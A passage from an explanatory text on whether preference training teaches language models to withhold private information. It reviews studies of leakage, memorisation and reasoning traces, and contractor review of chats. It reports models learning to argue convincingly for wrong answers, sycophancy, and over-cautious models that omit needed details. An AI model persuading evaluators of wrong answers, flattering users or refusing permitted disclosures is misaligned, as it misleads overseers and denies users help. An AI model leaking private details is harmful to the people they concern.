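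This defence is partly reasonable, because raters often judge arguments they have no time to verify. But the paper mentioned neither the missing passage nor the shortened one, and judges in the debate studies had other help in working out who was right. The set-up is also hard to call ordinary, because the model has to guess in more than four cases out of five. The evaluators' mistakes were real, so the experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to argue convincingly for wrong answers when neither it nor its judge can find the right one. But it is weak evidence about how often this happens when both can find the right answer.

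The corrected run also supports RLHF. Its reward model had learned from general human preferences and had no answer key, yet training against it raised accuracy by 23 percentage points from chance, which is 50 per cent with two options. Llama 3.1 could probably understand the stories quite well already, so here too training seems to have drawn out an existing ability.

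## Does RLHF teach a model to keep private information to itself?

The reasoning experiments used an answer key to check whether training had made the models more accurate or only more persuasive, but privacy questions have no answer key. Whether a model should give out a home address, for example, depends on whose address it is, who is asking and why, and careful people can disagree about it. Someone has to decide what the model should withhold before raters can reward discretion.

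### How do developers train a model to withhold something?

Developers usually start by writing a rule, which might say, for example, that the model may give the address of a dentist's practice but not of the dentist's home. They then collect prompts that touch on the rule, have the model write several answers to each, and ask raters who have read the rule to choose between them. Training then works as it does for any other preference, as in the phone-number example.

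The choice of prompts matters as much as the rule. If refusal is the best answer to every training prompt that mentions an address, a reward model can fit the data perfectly by favouring refusals whenever an address appears. The policy may then refuse to put a user's own address at the top of a letter. To prevent this, the training data must also include prompts that mention an address and for which sharing it is the best answer.

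OpenAI trained GPT-4 to reject intrusive requests, but its 2023 account of the model's privacy measures does not report the size of the effect. Researchers cannot isolate the effect by observing GPT-4 in use either, because OpenAI combined this training with several other measures. Experiments on open models provide better evidence.

### What general preference data did to privacy

Most public preference data has nothing to do with privacy. *More RLHF, More Trust?* tests how training on such data affects privacy. The researchers used Meta's Llama-7B and three models from Pythia, an open family built for research, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They applied SFT to each model, then trained one copy of the result with PPO and another with DPO. The data came from about 100,000 comparisons in Anthropic's public collection on helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model for PPO predicted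 the preferred answer in 69 per cent of comparisons left out of its training.

The privacy test had 1,800 prompts, 100 for each of 18 types of personal information. In each prompt, a user shares a piece of information, stresses that it is private, and then asks the model for it. Repeating the information counts as a leak. Averaged over the four models and both methods, leakage rose by 12 per cent from its level before any of this training. Most of the increase came from PPO and DPO rather than SFT.

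The 12 per cent is a relative change, so a model that had leaked in 50 per cent of the tests would now leak in 56 per cent. The 31 per cent improvement that the researchers report in recognising immoral actions is also relative, since the error rate fell from 56.8 per cent to 38.3 after PPO and 40.3 after DPO. But the same training made the models leak private information more often, more than doubled their agreement with stereotypes and lowered their accuracy on TruthfulQA by a quarter, while toxicity hardly changed.

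The researchers attribute the privacy result to comparisons about helpfulness. Raters usually prefer an answer that does what the user asked over one that does not, so the reward model learns to score compliance highly. In the privacy test, the user's latest request is for the secret. The researchers think training made the models more likely to fulfil recent requests without improving their understanding of why the earlier instruction mattered.

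They also estimated how much each training example had contributed to the changes they observed. For the two largest models, the average estimate for privacy was higher in the PPO and DPO stages than in SFT. This fits the explanation, although the method relies on several approximations and cannot show what would have happened with other data.

These models are small and old by current standards. The researchers expected larger models to behave similarly, because earlier work had found that size alone does not make a model more trustworthy, but they did not test any. The experiment also deliberately left out the data written for safety that developers add when training commercial assistants. The results are therefore good evidence that general preference training does not by itself teach a model to keep information private, but weak evidence about how a commercial assistant will behave.

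The test is also a little odd. In the paper's example, the system prompt forbids revealing phone numbers, and the user then supplies four people's numbers and asks for one of them. Repeating a number the user already has exposes nobody, so the test mostly measures which of two conflicting instructions the model follows. That still matters for privacy, because a company may put customer records into a prompt and rely on an instruction to stop the model from revealing them.

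### Preference pairs written for privacy

Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, tested whether adding comparisons about privacy would change the result. They took 500 pairs on helpfulness and 500 on harmlessness from the same Anthropic data, and added 269, 538 or 1,076 pairs about invented private identifiers. In each added pair, the preferred answer withheld the identifier and the rejected answer disclosed it. They then trained two of Google's Gemma models, with 270 million and 2 billion parameters, using DPO and measured how likely each model was to produce the identifiers.

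All the mixtures made the identifiers less likely. In the larger model, even the smallest amount of privacy data cut the average probability of each token in the hidden part of an identifier by a factor of about 80. The models stayed about as good at telling helpful answers from unhelpful ones. But as the privacy data increased, the smaller model's accuracy at telling harmless answers from harmful ones fell from 46 to 43 per cent, both worse than guessing. The larger model showed no steady decline.

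The factor of 80 is less impressive than it sounds. Yang and colleagues tested the models on the same 100 identifiers they had used to build the training pairs, so the result does not show that the models would protect other identifiers. The comparison model had never been trained on the identifiers, so it had none to reveal. Using the identifiers in rejected answers made the trained models even less likely than the comparison model to produce those strings.

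Szep, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared preference training with three alternatives on a more realistic problem. Their main dataset was 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. They trained models to read a patient's history and write a plan for follow-up care. The task did not require the names in the records, but a model can memorise names from its input even when it never has to write them.

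The researchers tried four ways to limit this:

- Differential privacy caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise to the updates. This gives a mathematical bound on how much any one example can change the result.
- Unlearning takes a trained model and trains it further to give certain names a lower probability.
- Regularisation applies much the same pressure during the original training instead of afterwards.
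- Preference training used DPO on pairs of passages, with the original text as the rejected version and a copy with the names masked as the preferred one. A program built these pairs, so no human rated anything.

They then counted how often each model produced a name that occurred anywhere in the dataset. The table gives the results for Llama models of two sizes. The small model's figures are averages over several training runs, and the large model's come from one run. The last column measures how closely the large model's plans resembled the doctors' plans, on a scale that goes up to 1.

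| Method | Names, 1 billion parameters, milder test | Names, 1 billion parameters, stricter test | Names, 8 billion parameters, stricter test | Quality of plans, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1,562 | 9,835 | 7,564 | 0.74 |
| Differential privacy | 327 | 7,013 | 6,594 | 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 1,631 | 10,066 | 11,215 | 0.64 |
| DPO | 1,343 | 6,930 | 43 | 0.70 |

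For the small model, differential privacy was the most dependable method. It cut the count by 79 per cent in the milder test, and its results varied much less between runs than DPO's. In the stricter test, the two were about equal. For the large model, DPO almost ended the leakage but lowered the quality of the plans by about 5 per cent, while differential privacy achieved little. Regularisation did badly, and in a single run with the small model, more names appeared than after ordinary fine-tuning. Applying DPO after differential privacy did not combine their strengths.

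Szep and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of the preference signal. This is plausible, since a larger model can more easily learn the general idea of masking names, but one training run is weak evidence.

The small Llama model produced 9,638 matching names in the stricter test before it had seen any of the hospital's records, almost as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the matches must therefore be common names that the model would have written anyway. The fall to 43 shows that DPO taught the large model to stop writing names, though it may still store them.

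### When is it right to share?

Masking every name suits a follow-up plan, but an assistant that books a medical appointment has to give the patient's name. Contextual integrity, the view of privacy that Carlini and colleagues borrowed, comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It describes a flow of information by five features:

- who sends the information
- who receives it
- whom it is about
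- what type of information it is
- on what terms it passes, including the purpose and any promise of confidence

A disclosure is a violation if it breaks the norms for that combination. A patient may phone a clinic and give a medical history to book an appointment, but a message from the same patient to a travel website should not include that history. By this standard, the test with the phone numbers is odd because the sender and the receiver are the same person, so only the terms are in dispute.

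Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, turned the theory into a reward. They had GPT-4 write 729 short scenarios, each with a task, a list of details that the task required and a list of details that were inappropriate to share. The model saw all the details mixed together without labels and had to complete the task. A program then searched its answer for keywords and calculated

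$$R=\frac{\text{required details present}}{\text{all required details}}-\frac{\text{restricted details present}}{\text{all restricted details}}$$

with a reward of −1 if the answer was in the wrong format. Suppose a booking requires a name, a date and a phone number, while a diagnosis and a bank balance are off limits. An answer with exactly the three required details earns 1. If it also mentions the diagnosis, it earns 0.5. An answer that leaves out the phone number but reveals nothing restricted earns 0.67. Refusing outright earns 0, and so does reciting all five details, so neither blanket refusal nor blanket disclosure is a good strategy.

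The researchers trained six models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO. The share of answers that contained everything required and nothing restricted rose for every model, from 24.5 to 73.4 per cent for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and from 37.5 to 50.0 per cent for the largest, a Qwen model. The gains carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate test in which a model uses tools and sends messages on a user's behalf. Leakage by a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters fell from 50.3 to 33.7 per cent, and its helpfulness rose slightly. This is a real improvement from a few hundred examples, but leaking in a third of cases is still far too often for an assistant with access to somebody's email.

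Strictly, this is RLVR rather than RLHF. GPT-4 decided what was appropriate, and the keyword search cannot recognise a restricted fact in other words.

### Asking people what counts as a leak

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, collected 3,516 sets of ratings from 599 people to base the reward on human judgement. In each fictional scenario, an AI agent had read a user's emails, calendar or files and then had to send a message or take a similar action. Raters saw two versions of that action and marked whether each one leaked something sensitive and whether it left out something the task needed. They also chose the version they preferred and explained why. They agreed about leaks 78 per cent of the time, slightly more often than InstructGPT's contractors had agreed about answers in general.

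The researchers used these ratings in two ways. The first was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained to predict the raters' preferences and their verdicts on leaks. The second used an untrained model as a judge. For each training scenario, the judge compared new versions, guided by what people had written about the two original ones. The table shows the results for a Nemotron model with 4 billion parameters, along with the same model trained with the keyword reward and three commercial models that were current in the first half of 2026. An answer is clean if it leaks nothing and includes everything needed.

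| Model | Leaks | Omits something needed | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron, keyword reward | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron, reward model trained on ratings | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron, judge that reads the ratings | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 10.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 36.1% | 37.3% |

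This is the most direct evidence that RLHF can teach a model discretion when raters are asked about it. Training against a reward model learned from human ratings halved the leaks. But the model achieved this partly by giving less information, so omissions rose from 53 to 62 per cent. The same happened, more strongly, with two Qwen models.

The way the researchers collected the ratings helps explain the omissions. Raters marked 58 per cent of the training answers as leaking but only 17 per cent as leaving something out. They did not see the emails and files behind a scenario, so they noticed a missing detail mainly when the other version contained it. The researchers thought there were too few omission marks to learn from, so they left them out of the reward model's training. As a result, withholding a sensitive detail clearly raised the reward, while withholding a useful one lowered it only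 slightly. The researchers had foreseen that models might send nearly empty messages, so they added a penalty for very short answers.

Leak rates don't measure over-refusal. A model that never says anything about anyone leaks nothing, but it is useless as an assistant. The commercial models faced a similar trade-off when the researchers simply told them to be careful about privacy. With that instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 went from leaking in 34.1 per cent of scenarios to 22.8 per cent, but went from omitting something needed in 10.8 per cent to 16.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 did better, with leaks falling to 14.5 per cent and omissions hardly changing.

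These leak rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which existing models had leaked. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged all the results in the table, which may have biased the results in their favor. Lan and colleagues, whose judge was an OpenAI model, left OpenAI's models out of their PrivacyLens results for this reason. The commercial models are also larger than Nemotron and have had much more training of every kind, so the table can't show why they did so much better.

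Private information may be even harder to protect in longer conversations. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) simulated conversations between two language models, one of which held private information that the other was trying to get. The models holding the information shared it with people who needed it and had a right to it, but also with people who did not.

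### Hints that a rater does not mark as leaks

A model can give away a fact without stating it. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that shops for a user and talks to a store's AI assistant. In one task, the user wanted cheap gardening gloves and mentioned in passing that their pension fund had collapsed. The agent never mentioned the pension to the store, but it said the customer had financial difficulties. A judge looking for disclosures did not flag the message.

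To measure such hints, the researchers wrote two versions of each task, with the same shopping request but different private details. Another model saw only what the store would see and guessed which version the agent had been given. If it guesses correctly with probability $p$, its advantage is $|2p-1|$, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for certainty. Even in the shopping sessions that the judge considered clean, the advantage was between 0.23 and 0.29, so the guesser was right about 62 to 65 per cent of the time.

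Training against explicit mentions made little difference to this. When He and colleagues penalised the agent for naming private details, it almost stopped doing so within 16 training steps, but it still hinted at them, and the guesser's advantage stayed between 0.31 and 0.88. The advantage reached zero only after step 21, when the agent stopped answering the store's assistant altogether, so the training never produced an agent that talked to the store without giving away private information.

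The researchers instead rewarded the agent for completing the task and penalised it according to how much its behaviour revealed about which version it had. In tasks that required talking to the store's assistant, the guesser's advantage fell from 0.81 to 0.03, barely better than chance, while the agent's success rate rose from 59 to 84 per cent. These were simulated shops with carefully paired tasks, and a developer would need to know in advance which details are irrelevant to a task. But the experiment suggests a limit to training on ratings, because an observer who collects hints may notice more than a rater who reads one message.

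### Private details in a model's reasoning

If the reward depends only on a model's answer, training puts no direct pressure on what appears in the reasoning before it. For example, Lan and colleagues instruct the model to go through each personal detail in its reasoning and consider whether sharing it is appropriate, but their keyword search checks only the final answer. A model that writes out a diagnosis in its reasoning, decides that it isn't needed to book parking at the clinic, and leaves it out of the booking receives the full reward.

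Private information in a model's reasoning does no harm if nobody else sees the reasoning. But some products display it, and Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found in *Leaky Thoughts* that it sometimes appears in the answer too. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age to a restaurant, then carried on reasoning inside the answer and stated the age. The researchers also found that an outsider can get a model to reveal its reasoning.

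The main test used 20 invented people with 26 personal details each, from names to health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a table or seeing a doctor. The models had to decide whether to share a given detail. They were also instructed to use placeholders instead of real details in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in only 5 per cent of its reasoning texts, and the seven other reasoning models did so in about 1 per cent or less. Real private details appeared in 19 to 78 per cent of the texts, depending on the model.

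Green and colleagues attribute most of the private details in a model's reasoning to simple recall. When a question concerns the user's age, the model tends to write the age down as it starts reasoning. Removing such details from the reasoning afterwards made the models less useful, so the models seem to make some use of them.

When three models had to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, on average their answers protected private details about 10 percentage points more often, but private details appeared in their reasoning about 12 points more often. Two of the models also became less willing to share details that they should have shared. Longer reasoning made them more cautious in general, rather than better at judging which disclosures were appropriate.

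Later tests found the same difference between reasoning and answers. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) covers four families of models that can reason before answering. In 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies, protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Switching reasoning on for Qwen3 8B reduced leaks in the answer from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of replies then contained a leak in the reasoning or the answer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think seldom exposed protected records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them when the reasoning was included. In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), which tests agents that combine information from several tools, reasoning lowered leakage in final answers only from 89.4 to 81.4 per cent, and some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning.

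A developer can hide the reasoning or filter it before anyone sees it. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares several filters, from simple rules to a large model acting as a judge, and finds that none works best for every model. A developer can instead train the model to keep private information out of its reasoning. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) treats the leaks as a failure to follow instructions. It trains models to follow general instructions about their reasoning, such as writing it in the voice of Albert Einstein, and uses no privacy examples. The idea is that a model that can follow such an instruction will also follow one to leave out personal details.

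Telling a model to keep personal information out of its reasoning seems to be enough for some models but not others. In *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest models they tested kept most of it out when told to, with little loss of usefulness, while weaker ones needed fine-tuning on examples of discreet reasoning. That would fit the results in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, where telling the open models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

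## Does a model forget the private information it has learned to withhold?

A model probably does not forget the private information it has learned to withhold, although the usual tests cannot settle the question. A model that has learned to refuse requests for a stranger's phone number may still have the number stored in its parameters. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a property of the model, from extraction, which is a property of its outputs. After RLHF, code-completion models still retained most of the text they had memorised during fine-tuning.

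### Why output tests miss stored information

The chance that a model gives out somebody's number is the product of two probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{true number})=\Pr(\text{answers})\times\Pr(\text{true number}\mid\text{answers})$$

Teaching a model to refuse lowers the first probability. Removing the number from its parameters lowers the second.

Suppose two models each answer one in 10,000 requests for a private number and refuse the rest. The first has memorised the number and gets it right in 90 per cent of its answers. The second was not trained on it and guesses right once in ten million answers. A tester who sends each model 1,000 requests has a 91 per cent chance of seeing no disclosure from the first and will almost certainly see none from the second, so the test will probably not distinguish them. If later training makes both models answer half of these requests, the first will disclose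 the number in 45 per cent of requests and the second in about one in 20 million.

Inspecting the parameters directly is impractical. Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK* that a full search would amount to working out everything the model has learned. Researchers therefore measure what they can extract, which underestimates what the model stores because better extraction methods may exist.

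A model can memorise far more text than it is likely to produce. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) calculated how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to continue passages from *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in a newer book by the same author, which came out too late to be in the training data. They excluded older text that the newer book quoted. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent of it was likely to appear within 100,000 attempts. The least likely memorised passage would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

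The web has many copies of a famous novel, so these percentages do not apply to phone numbers. But they show that a model can store text that no realistic test of its outputs would reveal.

Filtering a model's outputs does not remove the information either. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text, but the model still produced memorised information in slightly altered form (*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*).

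### The Enron experiment

If a model still stores private information and is merely unlikely to output it, later training could unintentionally make that output likely again. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with emails from the US energy company Enron. A federal regulator released the emails during an investigation, and they are now a standard source for research on memorisation.

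The researchers took 200 pairs of names and email addresses from the messages. They left out addresses that followed an obvious pattern, such as firstname.surname, because a model could guess those. As a control, they invented 100 employees and gave them addresses that do not appear in the emails.

They then used GRPO to train three models, already post-trained as assistants, on 1,052 short factual questions with answers from Wikipedia. A program gave a reward of 1 if the model's text contained the correct answer, 0.1 for any other text and 0 if the text was empty. None of the training data contained an email address.

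Before and after this training, the researchers gave each model the 200 names and asked for the matching addresses. Recall is the share of those addresses that the model produced in several attempts per name. In a second test, they asked for any Enron addresses, without naming anyone.

| Model | Recall, before → after | Genuine addresses listed without a name, before → after | Refusals when given a name, before → after |
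|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the three models at 671 billion parameters, could produce the addresses of 74 people after training, up from 31 before. The models never produced any of the invented addresses. When DeepSeek listed addresses freely, 82 per cent were genuine both before and after training, so it had not simply become more likely to invent them. Accuracy on 60 general-knowledge questions showed no lasting decline. A developer who checked only abilities and refusal rates before a release would have missed the change.

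Qwen3-8B answered about 14 per cent of the requests before training and 19 per cent afterwards, far too small a rise to account for a tenfold increase in recall. DeepSeek refused exactly as often as before. The training must therefore have worked mainly by raising the second probability in the formula above, the chance that a model is right when it does answer. The experiment shows that a model may have the right address stored even when it answers with a wrong one, not that training undid a learned refusal.

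The figures are probably on the high side, because the researchers reported each model at the point in training where its recall was best. For the smallest model, the number rose only from one address to ten. The largest model had the largest absolute increase, but the three models also differ in design and training data, so size may not be the reason. The study covers only one collection of English emails and one kind of personal information, which the model had to reproduce exactly.

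The training questions may also have been more closely related to private information than they were said to be. Zhang and Mireshghallah describe them as free of personal information, but one of their examples asks for a named person's birthday. Although the answer was public, rewarding a model for recalling details about obscure people is fairly close to rewarding it for recalling their email addresses. Questions about topics such as rivers and chemical elements might have had a smaller effect.

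### Why would training on facts bring out addresses?

Reinforcement learning probably makes a model better at retrieving what it already knows. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models from three families to answer factual questions without writing out any reasoning, then tested them on facts that had not appeared in that training. On one set of questions, a Llama model's accuracy rose from 30 to 46 per cent. The trained models often did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the original models could usually retrieve the same facts.

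Like the pass@k results for reasoning, this suggests that training mostly turns answers the model was unlikely to give into its most likely ones. Some of those answers had been very unlikely before training. Of the questions that a model had got wrong in all 128 attempts, it answered between 6 and 13 per cent correctly after training.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) supports the same explanation. DeepSeek-V3 scored 24 percentage points below the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a test of medical concepts. Prompts that led DeepSeek-V3 step by step through the hierarchy of concepts reduced the gap to 7 points, so its parameters must already have contained much of the information it had failed to recall.

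If this is right, later training should bring out personal information only in models that have seen it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sleeping Secrets* with two matched models. One had learned a set of email addresses and then become worse at recalling them after further training on unrelated text. The other had never seen them. The researchers then made the same change to both models. Recovery of the addresses rose from 42 to 63 per cent in the first model and did not rise in the second.

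The models tested were small, with at most about 4 billion parameters. The effect was also much weaker after unlearning, and when the link between a person and the information was arbitrary. A phone number has no connection with its owner's name, so it may be harder to recover than an email address.

### Would RLHF have the same effect?

Zhang and Mireshghallah used RLVR, so their results may not apply to training on human ratings. An answer key rewards correct recall more consistently than raters do, and the researchers also left out the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes. In *Beyond Reasoning*, DPO barely improved recall. The Llama model that gained 16 points from reinforcement learning gained less than one from DPO. Direct preference learning may therefore bring out fewer stored addresses than reinforcement learning does, though Yang and colleagues did not test personal information.

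The difference between the methods matters less for a finished assistant, because most developers use several of them. In the textbook order, RLVR comes after preference training. A model could learn from raters' feedback to withhold private information, pass a privacy test, and then become better at recalling personal details while training on checkable questions. Customers who fine-tune the model may change it again, so a privacy test is good evidence only about the version tested.

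### Could the models be guessing?

An email address is much shorter than the match researchers usually require as evidence of memorisation, which is about 50 tokens, or 37 words. A model may produce a shorter phrase by chance or piece it together from the prompt. Cooper accepts that further training can reveal memorised text, but criticises a study of copyrighted books for counting matches of only five words.

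Cooper and colleagues tested for memorisation in OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage from its training data, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly in 7.5 per cent of cases. It also did so for 1.8 per cent of passages from entries too recent to be in the data, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just good prediction. When the test required 50 matching tokens instead of 10, these false matches almost disappeared.

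Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that many reported leaks of personal information are guesses of this kind. They tested three models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. When they gave the largest model the text that came just before an email address or phone number in its training data, it correctly completed about 1 per cent of the email addresses and 0.2 per cent of the phone numbers.

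Most of these successes occurred because the prompt already contained much of the answer. When the model produced the correct email address, the prompt contained a string that made up about 90 per cent of it on average, compared with 50 per cent when the model failed. In many of the phone-number cases, the text had just given a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When the prompt revealed less than half of the target, the model almost never succeeded.

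When the researchers gave the model only a person's name, it found the email address in fewer than one case in a thousand. About 80 per cent of the addresses it found were at Gmail, typically with the person's name before the @ sign. The best evidence that the model was guessing rather than remembering comes from a test on nearly 17,000 examples from outside its training data. With equally strong clues, it completed these about as often as the examples it had seen.

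This is a serious objection to any study that counts correct addresses without controls. Zhang and Mireshghallah partly answered it by removing the obvious patterns and adding the test that names nobody. But their invented addresses all had an unusual form, a few letters followed by two digits, so a model guessing in Enron's normal style would never have produced one. Cooper and colleagues recommend controls with the same format as the real targets. The test that names nobody also seems to count any genuine Enron address, including those that follow the usual pattern, and a model could construct some of these from the names of well-known employees. The results for the 200 selected addresses are therefore the stronger evidence. Guessing could produce a few of those addresses, but it does not easily explain why recall more than doubled in the largest model.

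The findings of Luo and colleagues are limited because the researchers tested older models that had not been through post-training and looked only at outputs. A low score on such a test cannot show that the information is absent. Qwen3-8B produced one of the 200 Enron addresses at first, so by the same standard it would have appeared to hold almost none of them.

Their conclusion that leakage is negligible also depends on whether one counts the share of output that is real or the total number of real details. When they asked the largest model for lists of contact details without naming anyone, only about 0.3 per cent of its output was real, but that came to 140 email addresses and 2,074 phone numbers. Many of the addresses the models produced were generic, such as a company's information desk, but a low rate does not help a private person whose number is on the list.

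*Rethinking the Role of Verbatim Memorization in LLM Privacy* found that better word-for-word memorisation did not always make a model leak more in conversation, either. The researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies, then trained them to chat. It was easier to get information out of models that were good at working with knowledge, even when they were smaller. This is consistent with the Enron result, where training that improved recall of facts also improved recall of addresses.

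### How common is memorised personal information?

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a policy brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) argues that memorised personal information is atypical and that privacy law should concentrate on what models disclose. In recent tests, leading models continued a passage of training text word for word in about 1 to 4 per cent of cases. Models most often memorise text that appears many times, such as licences and email signatures. According to Stout, people with a large presence on the web, such as academics and journalists, are most at risk, and a model is unlikely to reproduce a detail about a private person that appeared only once.

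The point about repetition is well supported, but the percentages are a poor measure of the risk to people. They measure the share of passages or outputs that match the training text, and most of that text is not personal. Stout acknowledges that we cannot tell from them whether someone could get a model to reveal sensitive information. Even a very small share of a training set with trillions of tokens could include details about many people.

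The brief's figure of about 0.1 per cent for the rate of memorised text in the GPT-2 study by Carlini and colleagues is also misleading. They generated 600,000 samples but checked only 1,800, chosen as the most promising, and confirmed memorised text in 604 of these, about a third. The true rate for all 600,000 is unknown, but it is at least 0.1 per cent.

Stout's legal argument does not depend on the exact rate. Under the US federal laws that the brief surveys, liability usually follows from disclosing or misusing information, and storing information in a model's weights does not by itself disclose it. This is a reasonable account of when harm occurs, but it is less helpful to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, because stored information that does no harm today may come out after the next round of training.

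### Keeping personal data out of the pretraining text

A model cannot memorise personal information that was removed before pretraining, so later training cannot undo this kind of protection. The second of Li and colleagues' matched models illustrates this. Refusal training, by contrast, has to hold up against every new way of asking and every later update.

The removal is usually incomplete. Filters look for set categories, such as names, addresses and identification numbers, but a passage can identify somebody without containing any of them. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that such removal reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but does not necessarily end it. Developers also delete repeated documents, which according to Stout can cut word-for-word memorisation by a factor of ten. This helps most with details that appear on many pages.

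Removing everything about people would also make a model much less useful, since it could no longer answer questions such as who wrote a book or who was president in 2006. *Hubble* (2025) presents a set of models built for research on memorisation, and includes biographies in their pretraining text because they are widely available on the web and are a common source of personal information. The paper says that sensitive personal data would ideally be kept out of training altogether, but that privacy law in practice weighs people's rights against commercial interests. Developers must also decide what to filter out before pretraining. If someone asks a year later for their details to be deleted, changing the filter will not affect existing models.

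A filter also cannot stop a model from inferring private information. Hartmann and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from its training data who a student's supervisor is and where that supervisor teaches. The model can then name the student's university, even if no document in the data states where the student studies.

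## What happens to private information in the feedback?

Feedback brings new personal information into training through users' conversations, no matter how carefully a developer filters the pretraining text. A contractor may read a conversation to rate the model's answers, or a model trained on the conversation may repeat part of it to another user.

### The people who read the conversations

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, published on the technology site 404 Media in September 2026, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations between users and ChatGPT, in a programme codenamed Project Lily. Cox had seen the contractors' instruction guides, their rating system and some of the users' prompts.

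A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what a user wrote, which may include a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several answers from ChatGPT. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the ratings run from one to seven. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, a fault that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made worse in the GPT-4o update. Paid raters can mark down flattery that users enjoy, but they have to read users' conversations to do so.

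The dashboard does not show usernames, but above the prompt it sometimes shows a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they live. Contractors presumably need some of this to judge whether a personalised answer suits the user. It also makes the user easier to recognise, since a town, a job and an illness may together point to one person. The guides tell contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information, but by then the contractor has read it, and some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote.

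Business Insider had published a similar account of Meta in August 2025. Contractors who worked on Meta's chatbot through the rater platforms Outlier and Alignerr said they regularly saw users' full names, phone numbers and email addresses, and sometimes explicit photographs. Some who had also worked on other companies' projects said unredacted details were more common in Meta's. Meta replied that it deliberately limited what contractors saw and told them how to handle any personal information they did see. In both accounts, people confide in chatbots and raters read some of what they confide. The Meta contractors described direct identifiers, whereas the identifying material in Cox's account comes mostly from the context around a prompt.

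Using outside contractors also means that more companies handle the work. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI pays its reviewers through Mercor, a company that supplies people to train AI. Mercor suffered a data breach in 2026. The resulting lawsuits allege that it exposed recordings of contractors' job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputes the claims, and the breach had no reported connection with Project Lily. But a screenshot of a reviewer's computer could easily include a user's conversation, so the privacy of the feedback partly depends on how well such companies protect their workers' data.

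### What the filter catches

OpenAI told Cox that a version of its Privacy Filter, a small model that finds and masks personal details, processes conversations before contractors see them. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed with Intelligence* (2025) describes using the filter to mask personal information in training data too. A detail the filter misses could therefore reach both the contractors and the model.

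The public version of the filter looks for eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. On a standard test whose labels OpenAI had corrected, it caught 98 per cent of these items. But a long conversation can contain many of them. If one has ten and the filter has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each, at least one item will get through about 18 per cent of the time.

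The filter can also do much worse on unfamiliar material. On one specialised test, its F1 score, which combines how much it catches with how often its flags are correct, was 54 per cent until OpenAI trained it on a small amount of similar data. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references to private matters, and says it is "not an anonymization tool".

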